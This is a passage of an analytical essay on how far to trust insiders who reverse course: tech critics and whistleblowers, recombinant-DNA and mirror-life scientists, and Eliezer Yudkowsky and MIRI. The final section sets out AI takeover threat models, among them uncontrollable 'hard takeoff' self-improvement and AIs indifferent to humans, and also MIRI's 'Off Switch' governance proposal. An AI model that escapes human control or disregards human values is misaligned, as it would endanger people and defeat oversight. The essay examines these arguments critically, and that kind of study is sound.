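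### Farrell's complaint about the "prodigal techbro"

In "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020), Maria Farrell objected to the welcome that converts like Harris receive. She had long worked on the nonprofit side of technology. Her title refers to the Bible story of a son who wastes his inheritance, ends up starving and goes home ready to work as a servant. His father throws him a feast, and the brother who stayed and worked complains that he never got one.

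Unlike the prodigal son, Farrell's technology executive never loses his status. He goes from a company that turned out to be harmful to book deals and TED talks, without admitting that he got things wrong and people were hurt. Activists who never took money from Google or Facebook get far less attention. Her examples include Nighat Dad, who defends online freedom of expression and privacy in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein, who runs Privacy International and had worked on technology and human rights for more than 20 years.

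She welcomes the converts' warnings, writing that she is "thrilled" that Harris exposes his former employer's tricks and glad that Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, testified to Congress about it. On substance, she disagrees with them about remedies. She thinks converts want to restore the founders' good intentions, when the industry needs structural change. That may be true of some of them, but she describes a type and does not quote what Harris or McNamee proposed.

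Farrell's most detailed example is Ross Lajeunesse, a former Google lobbyist who wrote that the company had changed. She replies that Google was already avoiding taxes and disregarding privacy when he joined in 2008, and that it had only begun to treat some insiders the way it treated outsiders. If she is right, he was slow to see what his employer was like, and that is a reason to doubt his judgment even if he is honest.

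#### Whether converts crowd out other critics

Farrell also argues that a warm welcome creates a moral hazard, because people can make their money first and repent later. This is possible, but few people can have joined Google in 2008 planning to denounce it. The welcome probably has more effect on employees who already have doubts and are deciding whether to leave. If so, a colder welcome would keep some of them quiet.

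Readers of *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (Maria, 2020), the blog post in which Farrell announced her essay, raised other objections. One thought audiences listen to converts because they enjoy stories of betrayal, and doubted that anyone else would be heard if the converts kept quiet. Another saw no evidence that the men she named took their status for granted.

At least some long-standing critics welcomed insiders' help. In Free Press' *Latest Whistleblower Confirms Facebook's Pattern of Allowing Disinformation and Hate* (2021), the campaign group's co-chief executive said the leaks by Haugen and others confirmed what many people had been "sounding the alarm about for years", and called the information immensely important. Insiders who offer only opinions compete with earlier critics for the same invitations, but those who bring documents can make the earlier critics more credible.

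Nieman Lab's *The end of the Silicon Valley insider–critic* extends the complaint to Haugen, comparing her path from whistleblower to the Aspen Ideas Festival with a "cynical face-saving measure". It says the real experts are reporters and commentators who never took Silicon Valley's money. But reporters could not have written the 2021 stories without documents from a Facebook employee. The charge also fits Haugen less well than it would fit an early executive, because she joined Facebook after its best-known scandals and stayed less than two years.

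### Vinsel on critics who repeat the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, has a different objection. In a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, he coined the word "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype about a technology. The paper's example is a U.S. senator who worried that emotion-recognition software would let governments pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. He assumed that the software works as well as its sellers claim, but if it works badly, the people in danger are those it wrongly picks out.

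Vinsel's targets included *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film in which Harris is the central figure. Social media companies tell advertisers that they can predict and influence what people do. A critic who says that they control people's minds accepts this sales pitch and objects only on moral grounds. The film does this when it portrays an algorithm as three men at a control panel who manipulate a teenager. When a journalist questioned these scenes, Harris replied that he was a subject of the film, not its director, according to Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity*.

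Former employees may be especially prone to this mistake. "I helped build a machine that controls billions of people" sounds like a statement against interest, but it also flatters the speaker's skill. The speaker may still be sincere, after years among colleagues who believed in the machine's power.

An experiment during the 2020 U.S. election tested part of the claim. Researchers working with Meta switched some users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. After three months, those users had spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. The experiment was short, and other users kept the algorithmic feed, but the result suggests that designers may have much less power over what people believe than over how long they scroll.

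The charge of criti-hype is weaker against Haugen's documents. Facebook never advertised Instagram as bad for girls' body image, so anyone who cites the slide about that harm is not repeating a sales pitch.

### What bad motives can and cannot establish

Farrell and Vinsel mostly avoid claiming that converts are lying. Other critics are less careful, and when they argue that a reversal was self-serving, they often only name a motive. Each motive they allege would leave different evidence.

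| Alleged motive | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Someone paid or promised to pay before the warning, or the claims changed to suit whoever was paying | The speaker turned down more money than the warning brought in |
| Attention | The claims grew more dramatic as the audience grew | The speaker first raised the problem in private, as Harris and Béjar did |
| Grievance | The speaker complained about the danger only after a dismissal or a lost promotion | Dated complaints from before the dispute |
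| Legal protection | The speaker was already in legal trouble and gained leniency by talking | Speaking created a legal risk that silence would have avoided |
| Market advantage | The speaker or a backer sells a substitute, or the proposed rules mainly hurt rivals | The speaker supports rules that would hurt their own business |
| Absolution | The speaker apologizes in general terms and blames "the system" | The speaker names their own decisions and who was harmed |

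The desire for absolution is the hardest of these motives to test, because sincere people also want forgiveness. In *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers*, Loeb mocks the insiders in *The Social Dilemma* for repeating that they "meant well". Insiders who say this may be playing down their own part, but they have no obvious reason to invent the danger. If they only wanted to feel innocent, they would do better to deny that the product did any harm.

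Haugen's disclosures to the SEC could support two of the charges. The agency can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case. The law also protects people who report to the agency from retaliation, though Haugen would not have needed that protection if she had kept quiet.

Critics draw three conclusions from such motives. One, that the warning is false, never follows. Facebook's slide about body image would contain the same words even if Omidyar had paid Haugen a million dollars.

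A self-serving motive can also justify giving the speaker's unsupported word less weight, if it raises the chance of a false warning. As with Wigand, though, this applies to Haugen's view of what executives were thinking, not to a document that Facebook has acknowledged as its own.

The last conclusion is that other people deserve the platform. This is mainly what Farrell argues, and it could be right even if every convert were honest and correct. The argument is about fairness, but it also bears on whom to believe. Former employees are better witnesses to what a company knew because they had access. But people who identified a danger years earlier from public information have shown good judgment, so they may well be better at predicting what will happen next.

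People who question critics' motives also tend to overlook the insiders who say nothing. Employees who stay have salaries, shares and friends to protect, and many have signed confidentiality agreements. Anyone who discounts a former employee's warning because of a speaking fee should also discount a current employee's reassurance because of a salary, which is often larger. Haugen told Cadwalladr that "it's not free to keep a secret", meaning that secrecy burdens the person who keeps it. In KUAR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), she applies her experience to AI and argues for helping more insiders speak out.

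### Research on people who leave movements

Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about whether to believe people who leave a group and denounce it. David Bromley, who edited *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), classifies people who leave by how society regards the group. Someone who leaves a respected organization usually goes quietly. A whistleblower leaves an organization that has both defenders and critics, such as a company, and takes a complaint to an outside authority. An apostate, in his sense, leaves a group that most people consider dangerous and joins its organized opponents.

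Bromley argues that those opponents reward leavers for telling a particular story, in which the group captures an innocent person who later escapes. Haugen fits his description of a whistleblower. *The Social Dilemma* is closer to an apostate's story, because its technologists say that they and their families were addicted too.

Bryan Wilson, a British sociologist, went further and argued that researchers and courts should not readily treat apostates as reliable witnesses, because apostates need to justify their past and so present themselves as victims. The Church of Scientology, which many former members have accused of abuse, has an interest in this conclusion and distributes an essay in which he argues for it, but that doesn't make him wrong.

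Some evidence suggests that new allies affect what people say about a group they have left. James Lewis surveyed 154 former members of controversial religions in the 1980s and found that those who had been counseled or "deprogrammed" by the groups' opponents described their old religion more harshly than those who had not. People with worse experiences may have been more likely to seek counseling, although that cannot explain the answers of those whose families forced them into it. The survey also can't show which description was more accurate.

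Benjamin Zablocki and Phillip Lucas, studying different religious communities, each compared leavers with members who stayed. Neither found the leavers clearly less reliable. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi pointed out that when new religious movements ended in catastrophe, hostile outsiders and former members had been closer to the truth than anyone else. But because he looked only at catastrophes, his sample would leave out groups whose former members made false accusations and where nothing terrible happened.

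Two famous cases suggest judging an insider's account by details that a stranger can check. In June 1978 Deborah Layton, who had escaped from the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown in Guyana, swore in an affidavit that its leader was rehearsing a mass suicide. More than 900 people died there that November. In 1836 Maria Monk published a best-selling account of murders in a Montreal convent from which she said she had escaped. A New York newspaper editor exposed her by touring the building and finding that it did not match her description. Both women had reason to hate the place they described, and both told a story of captivity, so a reader could not have known from their motives or style which one to believe.

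Haugen's own account of 2021 raises a milder form of Bromley's worry. She told Cadwalladr that when she first went to the journalist Horwitz, there were things they did not yet know, and that they were "pencilling the lines together". Horwitz therefore helped her interpret the documents, and probably helped her choose which ones to copy, but he had no part in writing them.

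## Biologists who halted their own research

Biologists have twice tried to stop something before anyone had made it. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms. In 2024 a larger group warned against creating bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Frances Haugen and Jeffrey Wigand warned about products that millions of people were already using, and their employers' files supported them. The biologists had no records of harm because none had happened, so they had to give technical reasons that other scientists could check.

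### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into E. coli, a common laboratory bacterium. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected that E. coli also lives in the human gut. Berg asked other scientists about the danger and postponed the experiment when they could not rule it out.

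Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer soon made it much easier to produce recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* recounts that the National Academy of Sciences then asked Berg to lead a study group. The group included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They said their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and admitted that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

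The eleven signers were restricting their own work, and their letter cites experiments by Cohen, Boyer and two other signers as examples of what the new methods could do. But each of them gave up less by pausing because their rivals paused too. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that everyone observed the moratorium. Berg's decision to wait in 1971 is better evidence of sincerity, since a competitor could have done the experiment in the meantime.

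Little money was at stake in July 1974, but that November Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Unlike DuPont, which had a substitute to sell, the signers had no obvious way to profit from public fear of the technique, and two of them, Cohen and Boyer, stood to lose by it.

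About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most experiments could resume, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Many experiments would have to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The scientists also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

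The historian Luis Campos called Asilomar, often described as a model of scientists governing themselves, "incredibly messy and human" in an interview for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). He said participants started writing guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to the guidelines, but it can't explain why Berg and his colleagues called for the pause.

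### The Cambridge hearings

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into rules for its grants in June 1976. That same month, the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a laboratory for moderately risky recombinant DNA work. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarreled with Harvard for years and talked of Frankenstein. Biologists testified on both sides, and the opponents included George Wald, a Harvard professor and Nobel laureate.

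In July the council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and later extended the halt. It also appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to study the question. After about four months the board recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than the NIH required, and the council made those precautions law in February 1977.

Judging by the hearings, some of the public believed the scientists' warning more readily than their later reassurance. This may be because the warning went against the scientists' interests, while many of those offering reassurance wanted to use the new laboratory. The residents' board seems to have settled the dispute because it had no such interest and the council could enforce its advice. The students in Slovic's survey responded well to a similar board for a nuclear plant.

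Cambridge had an unusually combative mayor and many politically active professors, so it is a poor guide to the whole country. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none.

### Looser rules and Watson's regret

The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. Researchers had found that the usual laboratory strain of E. coli survived poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists had also given mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumor virus. In results published in 1979, the bacteria infected the mice rarely or not at all, while the virus itself infected them easily. Some biologists replied that results from one virus could not be generalized to all the others.

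Watson had changed his mind well before those results. He argued for ending the pause at Asilomar, and by 1977 he was saying publicly that he regretted signing the letter. He thought it had frightened people about a danger without evidence, and that the rules wasted money and delayed cancer research. He also pointed out that laboratories already handled microbes known to cause disease.

Watson had a motive to play down the danger, because the rules restricted tumor virus research at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which he directed. But the mouse experiments later supported his view that the danger was small.

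### When the harm does not appear

The lack of an epidemic does not prove that Berg's warning was foolish, though it may look that way now. A predicted harm can fail to occur because it was never possible, because precautions prevented it, or because it was unlikely, as the warner had correctly said.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a warner is right about the risk or that there is no danger. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the listener should still believe the warner after nothing happens.

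| Chance of disaster, according to the warner | Belief if nobody took precautions | Belief if precautions halved the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 43% |
| 90% | 9% | 35% |

When a disaster doesn't happen, someone who was nearly certain it would should lose a great deal of credibility, but someone who gave it a 10% chance should lose hardly any. Even if ten independent disasters each had a 10% chance, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none happened. A listener therefore has to know what the warner predicted and what people did in response. Berg and colleagues gave no probability and said they lacked data, so the absence of an epidemic contradicts very little in their letter.

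Since the NIH relaxed its rules, laboratories have done enormous numbers of recombinant DNA experiments with light precautions and caused no known epidemic, so the danger from most of them must have been small. But Berg and his colleagues could not have known this when they asked for a pause to assess the risks.

Watson's complaint is more persuasive if it means biologists already knew enough in 1974 to dismiss the danger. The signers were mostly molecular biologists and biochemists, and specialists in infectious disease might have reassured them sooner. Whether that would have justified skipping the pause depends on how much a seven-month delay mattered, and the delay was much longer for tumor virus research.

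The signers' reputations among scientists seem to have survived. One sign is that scientists worried about new biological dangers, including mirror life, returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for a conference named after the spirit of the first one. Berg's 1980 Nobel Prize is poor evidence of how people judged the warning, because he won it for his research.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

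Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA from only one form of its components, and their proteins almost entirely from one form of theirs. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) confirmed in November that nobody had created one and estimated that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

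Some biologists once thought that mirror life would be safe because it was so different from existing life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, a book by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church proposed mirror life as a contained system that would not affect other organisms. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the U.S. National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favorite. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the foundation awarded two grants that year, totaling nearly $4 million, for work toward mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared in the funding.

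By December 2024, Adamala and Church were among the 38 scientists who signed a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They explained that immune systems rely heavily on the shape of molecules to recognize invaders, and that many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape, so mirror bacteria might escape both. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe.

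#### What the scientists gave up

Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay had both hoped to help create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They gave up a goal that was at least a decade away, but they kept their jobs and could stay in their fields. Adamala and colleagues recommend no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs and say that most research on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. A skeptic could fairly say that the limits they chose required little sacrifice from them.

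Two of the signers wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, as far as their team knew. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) also found no group known to be trying. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, but those statements may refer to earlier plans.

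#### How they came to change their minds

People outside synthetic biology saw the problem first. Ornes reports that chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that natural organisms would be unable to attack mirror life, but synthetic biologists paid little attention because the technology seemed so remote. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells and attended the 2019 meeting, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there. The synthetic biologists' expertise in building organisms did not cover what mirror life would do to other living things. Adamala said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself.

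Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his concerns about mirror cells to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists with the same hope. In late 2023 and early 2024, the growing group asked experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was at first unconcerned because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that the immune system might not detect the bacteria in the first place.

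Hand's change of mind is better evidence that mirror life is dangerous than Adamala's decision to halt her own research, because he understood the immune system and had no mirror-life project. Still, the 38 signers include only people who ended up worried, so their agreement is less informative than the same agreement among randomly chosen immunologists.

The campaign's funding gives critics a reason to question the scientists' motives for reversing course. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was already looking for catastrophic biological risks when it began funding Esvelt's research in 2019. It also helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that the scientists co-founded to work on the problem. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop held at the nonprofit's request. A funder that looks for catastrophes probably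 makes false alarms more likely. But the scientists published a 299-page technical report, which critics can check for mistakes without knowing who funded the work.

#### Who objected and why

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, became a leading critic with a comment in *Nature*, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). He told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond current science, and he wants researchers to distinguish them from mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs. Restrictions might affect his own laboratory, so his position is less surprising than Adamala's. But the signers agree with him that the ability to make mirror organisms is at least a decade away.

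Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive badly. He also compared restricting the research this early to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime. Other scientists note that some natural sugars exist in both mirror-image forms and that the immune system can recognize both. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says that much of the discussion remains speculative because nobody knows how mirror organisms would behave.

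Scientists can safely test part of this disagreement by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, but they probably can't test all of it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British government meeting of experts, who thought that many of the risks would remain unknown unless someone created mirror life. If the warning stops anyone from creating it, nobody may ever learn whether the warning was necessary. Adamala's critics may never be able to point to decades of harmless experiments, as Berg's eventually could.

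#### What funders and governments did

No survey seems to have measured public trust in the scientists who signed the warning, so the evidence is indirect and comes from how institutions responded. At the 2025 Asilomar conference, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for science and culture, has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

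In 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines". In July the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for a category of dangerous research that includes the creation of mirror organisms. The policy does not stop privately funded work, and according to its text, doing so would require further legislation. Kalra and colleagues, at the research organization RAND, urged the United States to commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. One of them, Matthew Nicotra, had also signed the *Science* warning, so RAND's support is not fully independent of it.

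These results came quickly for a warning about something that does not exist, but institutions lose little by banning an organism that nobody is known to be building. Getting others to accept limits on useful work that might lead to such an organism would be a better test of the scientists' credibility. Adamala would stop short of mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the structures that make a cell's proteins. Zhu thinks they are worth developing because they might produce medicines more efficiently. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"* (2025) summarizes a proposal for a clear, workable line between acceptable and unacceptable research. Two of the people who proposed it, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the original warning.

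## From building AI to opposing it: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other former accelerationists

Like the biologists who turned against mirror bacteria, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, gave up a goal he had not yet reached. In 2000, aged 20, he founded the Singularity Institute with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted to build an AI smarter than any human as quickly as possible, which made him an "accelerationist" in the usual sense. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for a worldwide halt to that work. Yudkowsky left a detailed written record of both positions.

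### What Yudkowsky believed

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky criticizes his younger self and reconstructs the argument he held in 1997. He reasoned that nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If it has none, no action is better than any other, so people can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do. If it has one, philosophers have failed to find it, so someone should build a superintelligence that can. If the machine wipes out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, and building the machine was not wrong in either case.

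The argument assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, challenged this in an email exchange in December 1998. He pointed out that very intelligent people can be wicked, and proposed giving superintelligent machines strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought an AI should look for correct values rather than accept its builders' guesses, and that delay would only make things worse. Bostrom added that people would want such machines to be kind to humans in any case, and Yudkowsky replied that ensuring this would be immoral.

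In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed to finish the project by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, to produce weapons that could kill everyone. He wanted his supporters to oppose any regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or China. In 2023, he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large new AI systems, backed by an enforceable international agreement.

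### What changed his mind

By 2001 Yudkowsky had partly come round to Bostrom's view. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described how to design a benevolent AI, which he still meant to build. He dates the real break to late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he writes that an insight into optimization let him see what his 1997 proposals would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. He concluded that a well-meaning project with good arguments for going ahead could still kill everyone, and that he had to stop and admit he did not know how to build a safe AI.

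He gives two main reasons for not stopping sooner. The first was that people in the field respected projects with programmers and code, and anyone who admitted to not being ready lost status. The second was that he had never really believed he could fail fatally, much as teenagers who skip the seat belt don't quite believe in car crashes.

Yudkowsky changed his mind without any new observation about AI, and Bostrom had given him the main objection four years earlier. Unlike an engineer who turns against a reactor after finding a cracked weld, he could report only a flaw in an argument, which anyone can check without knowing who once overlooked it. His history therefore adds little to the case against building AI.

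The essay contains unusually little of the boasting that can appear in a builder's confession. Yudkowsky recalls persuading another would-be AI builder, whom he does not name, that safety mattered. The man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky decided that it would be too proud to say the same of himself, but he also refused to treat his lack of working code as an excuse.

### From research to campaigning

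The institute took another twenty years to become a campaign group. MIRI sets out the stages in its strategy update of January 2024.

| Period | Main effort |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building superhuman AI quickly |
| From about 2003 | Alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals safe for people |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with rationality and threats to humanity's survival |
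| 2013–2016 | Theoretical research on alignment |
| 2017–2020 | Alignment research with more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a new plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication |

In 2008, the year of Yudkowsky's essay, the institute was still helping to fund OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad, humanlike abilities. The project's leader, Ben Goertzel, held the title of Director of Research at the institute. The institute dropped OpenCog after a change of leadership.

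MIRI took its present name in 2013, but it states its original aim in its own strategy documents. A new name can hide an awkward past, as with the foundation that Philip Morris International funded.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and become somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. The public reaction in 2023 had surprised its staff. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

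*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states that MIRI's new aim is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI) and later use it for a coordinated halt.

In its strategy update, MIRI told supporters that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", though every other plan looked worse. It also published a dissent from a colleague who thought that research was still what MIRI did best. An organization that cared mainly about donations would probably have left out both. At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough money for about two more years and was unsure what would follow (MIRI, 2024). It depends on donors who worry about AI, which gives it a reason to keep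 warning, but that cannot explain why Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002, when his institute existed to build AI.

#### Whether the goal stayed the same

MIRI says its goal has always been to make the long-term future go well. By its own account, it only corrected a factual mistake, the belief that greater intelligence brings greater morality. It still wants humanity to develop superintelligence eventually and would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if that never happened.

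MIRI's summary is mostly fair, but Yudkowsky's values changed as well as his beliefs about the facts. In 1998 he thought it wrong to guarantee that a superintelligence would be kind to people, and now he wants to stop the technology because he thinks it would kill them. People judge leaders more harshly for dropping a moral position than for correcting a factual one, so listeners who know about the 1998 emails may be less forgiving than those who have read only the summary.

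### Goertzel's objection

Goertzel kept building AI and became one of the institute's best-informed critics. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he disputed its claim that anyone who built advanced AI without something like a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Since he could find no clear statement of the argument, he assembled one from four premises:

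- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly drift into disregarding humans.
- Once AI reaches a certain level, it will fairly probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it (a "hard takeoff").
- Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably friendly AI, it will very probably end badly for people.

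Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed from the premises, and thought the first premise was reasonably plausible. But human values seemed robust to him, because they have changed many times and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was very unlikely before an AI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and saw no way to estimate how one would turn out. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe, since nobody can define "safe" in exact mathematical terms. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, and let humanity decide what to do next.

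Goertzel had an interest in this conclusion because he was building an AGI himself, and the institute's sympathizers had been telling him they hoped he would fail. His opinion alone is therefore weak evidence. But he agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and he remained an adviser to the institute he was criticizing. He could have used the 2000 plan to embarrass Yudkowsky, but he argued about the premises instead.

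Events have partly supported Goertzel's view. AI systems improved over many public releases, companies learned how the systems behave by experimenting with them, and MIRI lost confidence that alignment research, including its own, would succeed in time. None of this tests the claim about hard takeoffs, which is about what happens once AI can greatly improve itself. Goertzel's plan also required humanity to choose its next step together, and competing companies have not waited for that.

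### Past certainty in the opposite direction

Other critics do use Yudkowsky's past against him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes an early text in which he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". It acknowledges that he has probably thought about AI risk more than anyone else and developed many of the first arguments, but says that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at every stage of his career. Its author later said that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

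Yudkowsky's target of building AI by 2010 is a poor addition to the list of failed forecasts, because in the plan 2010 was the deadline for building AI before nanotechnology arrived, not the most likely date. A better addition is Yudkowsky's (2000) announcement of his design for a self-improving AI, in which he wrote, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

Yudkowsky has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is reasonable for his opinions from that time, which he dropped more than twenty years ago, but less reasonable for the confidence with which he held them. A reader of the 2008 essay asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake. If Yudkowsky tends to be certain of extreme claims whatever the facts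 are, his certainty about extinction is weak evidence of the danger, and listeners have to judge his arguments without it.

Yudkowsky's old mistake supports one part of his present position. He learned that a clever person can make a convincing argument about superintelligence and be badly wrong, which is a good reason not to build one on the strength of such arguments. It is also a reason to doubt arguments that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone, including his own. A person can want a halt because nobody has shown the technology to be safe, without sharing Yudkowsky's confidence about what would happen without one.

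Eliezer Yudkowsky's history is good evidence that he means what he says. He changed his mind when AI companies had little money and few people had heard of the danger, so he could hardly have been following a fashion. He published his reasons and named his own mistakes, whereas many repentant insiders blame "the system". He also gave up a plan that had brought him a following, and had no substitute product to sell. Doubts remain about his judgment, or bias in what he knows.

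### The charge that he helped start the race

A different criticism is that Yudkowsky's warnings sped up what he feared. In a February 2023 post reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

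Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he is a good witness to what influenced its founding. But he was replying to a man who accused companies like his of endangering everyone, and it suited him to share the blame. Part of his claim has other support, since *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became an early backer.

If the charge is true, Yudkowsky misjudged how people would react to him. He told ambitious people that AI would be the most powerful technology ever, and some of them decided to build it before someone worse did. That is a reason to be wary of his advice on strategy, because MIRI's campaign depends on predicting how people will react. His mistake has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. How much he sped up AI development is also uncertain. Without him, someone else might have funded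 DeepMind, and the companies leading the field might have cared less about safety.

In a comment on the 2008 essay, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, warned Yudkowsky that anyone who insisted on solving safety before building a powerful AI was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered that researchers had to put their rivals out of their minds to see the problem at all. Legg replied that this did not change his point, because a small group trying to solve a harder version of the problem would probably lose the race and so have little effect on humanity's future.

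### The book and the Harvard audience

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill all humans. It became a bestseller, which shows that the book interested people but not that it convinced them.

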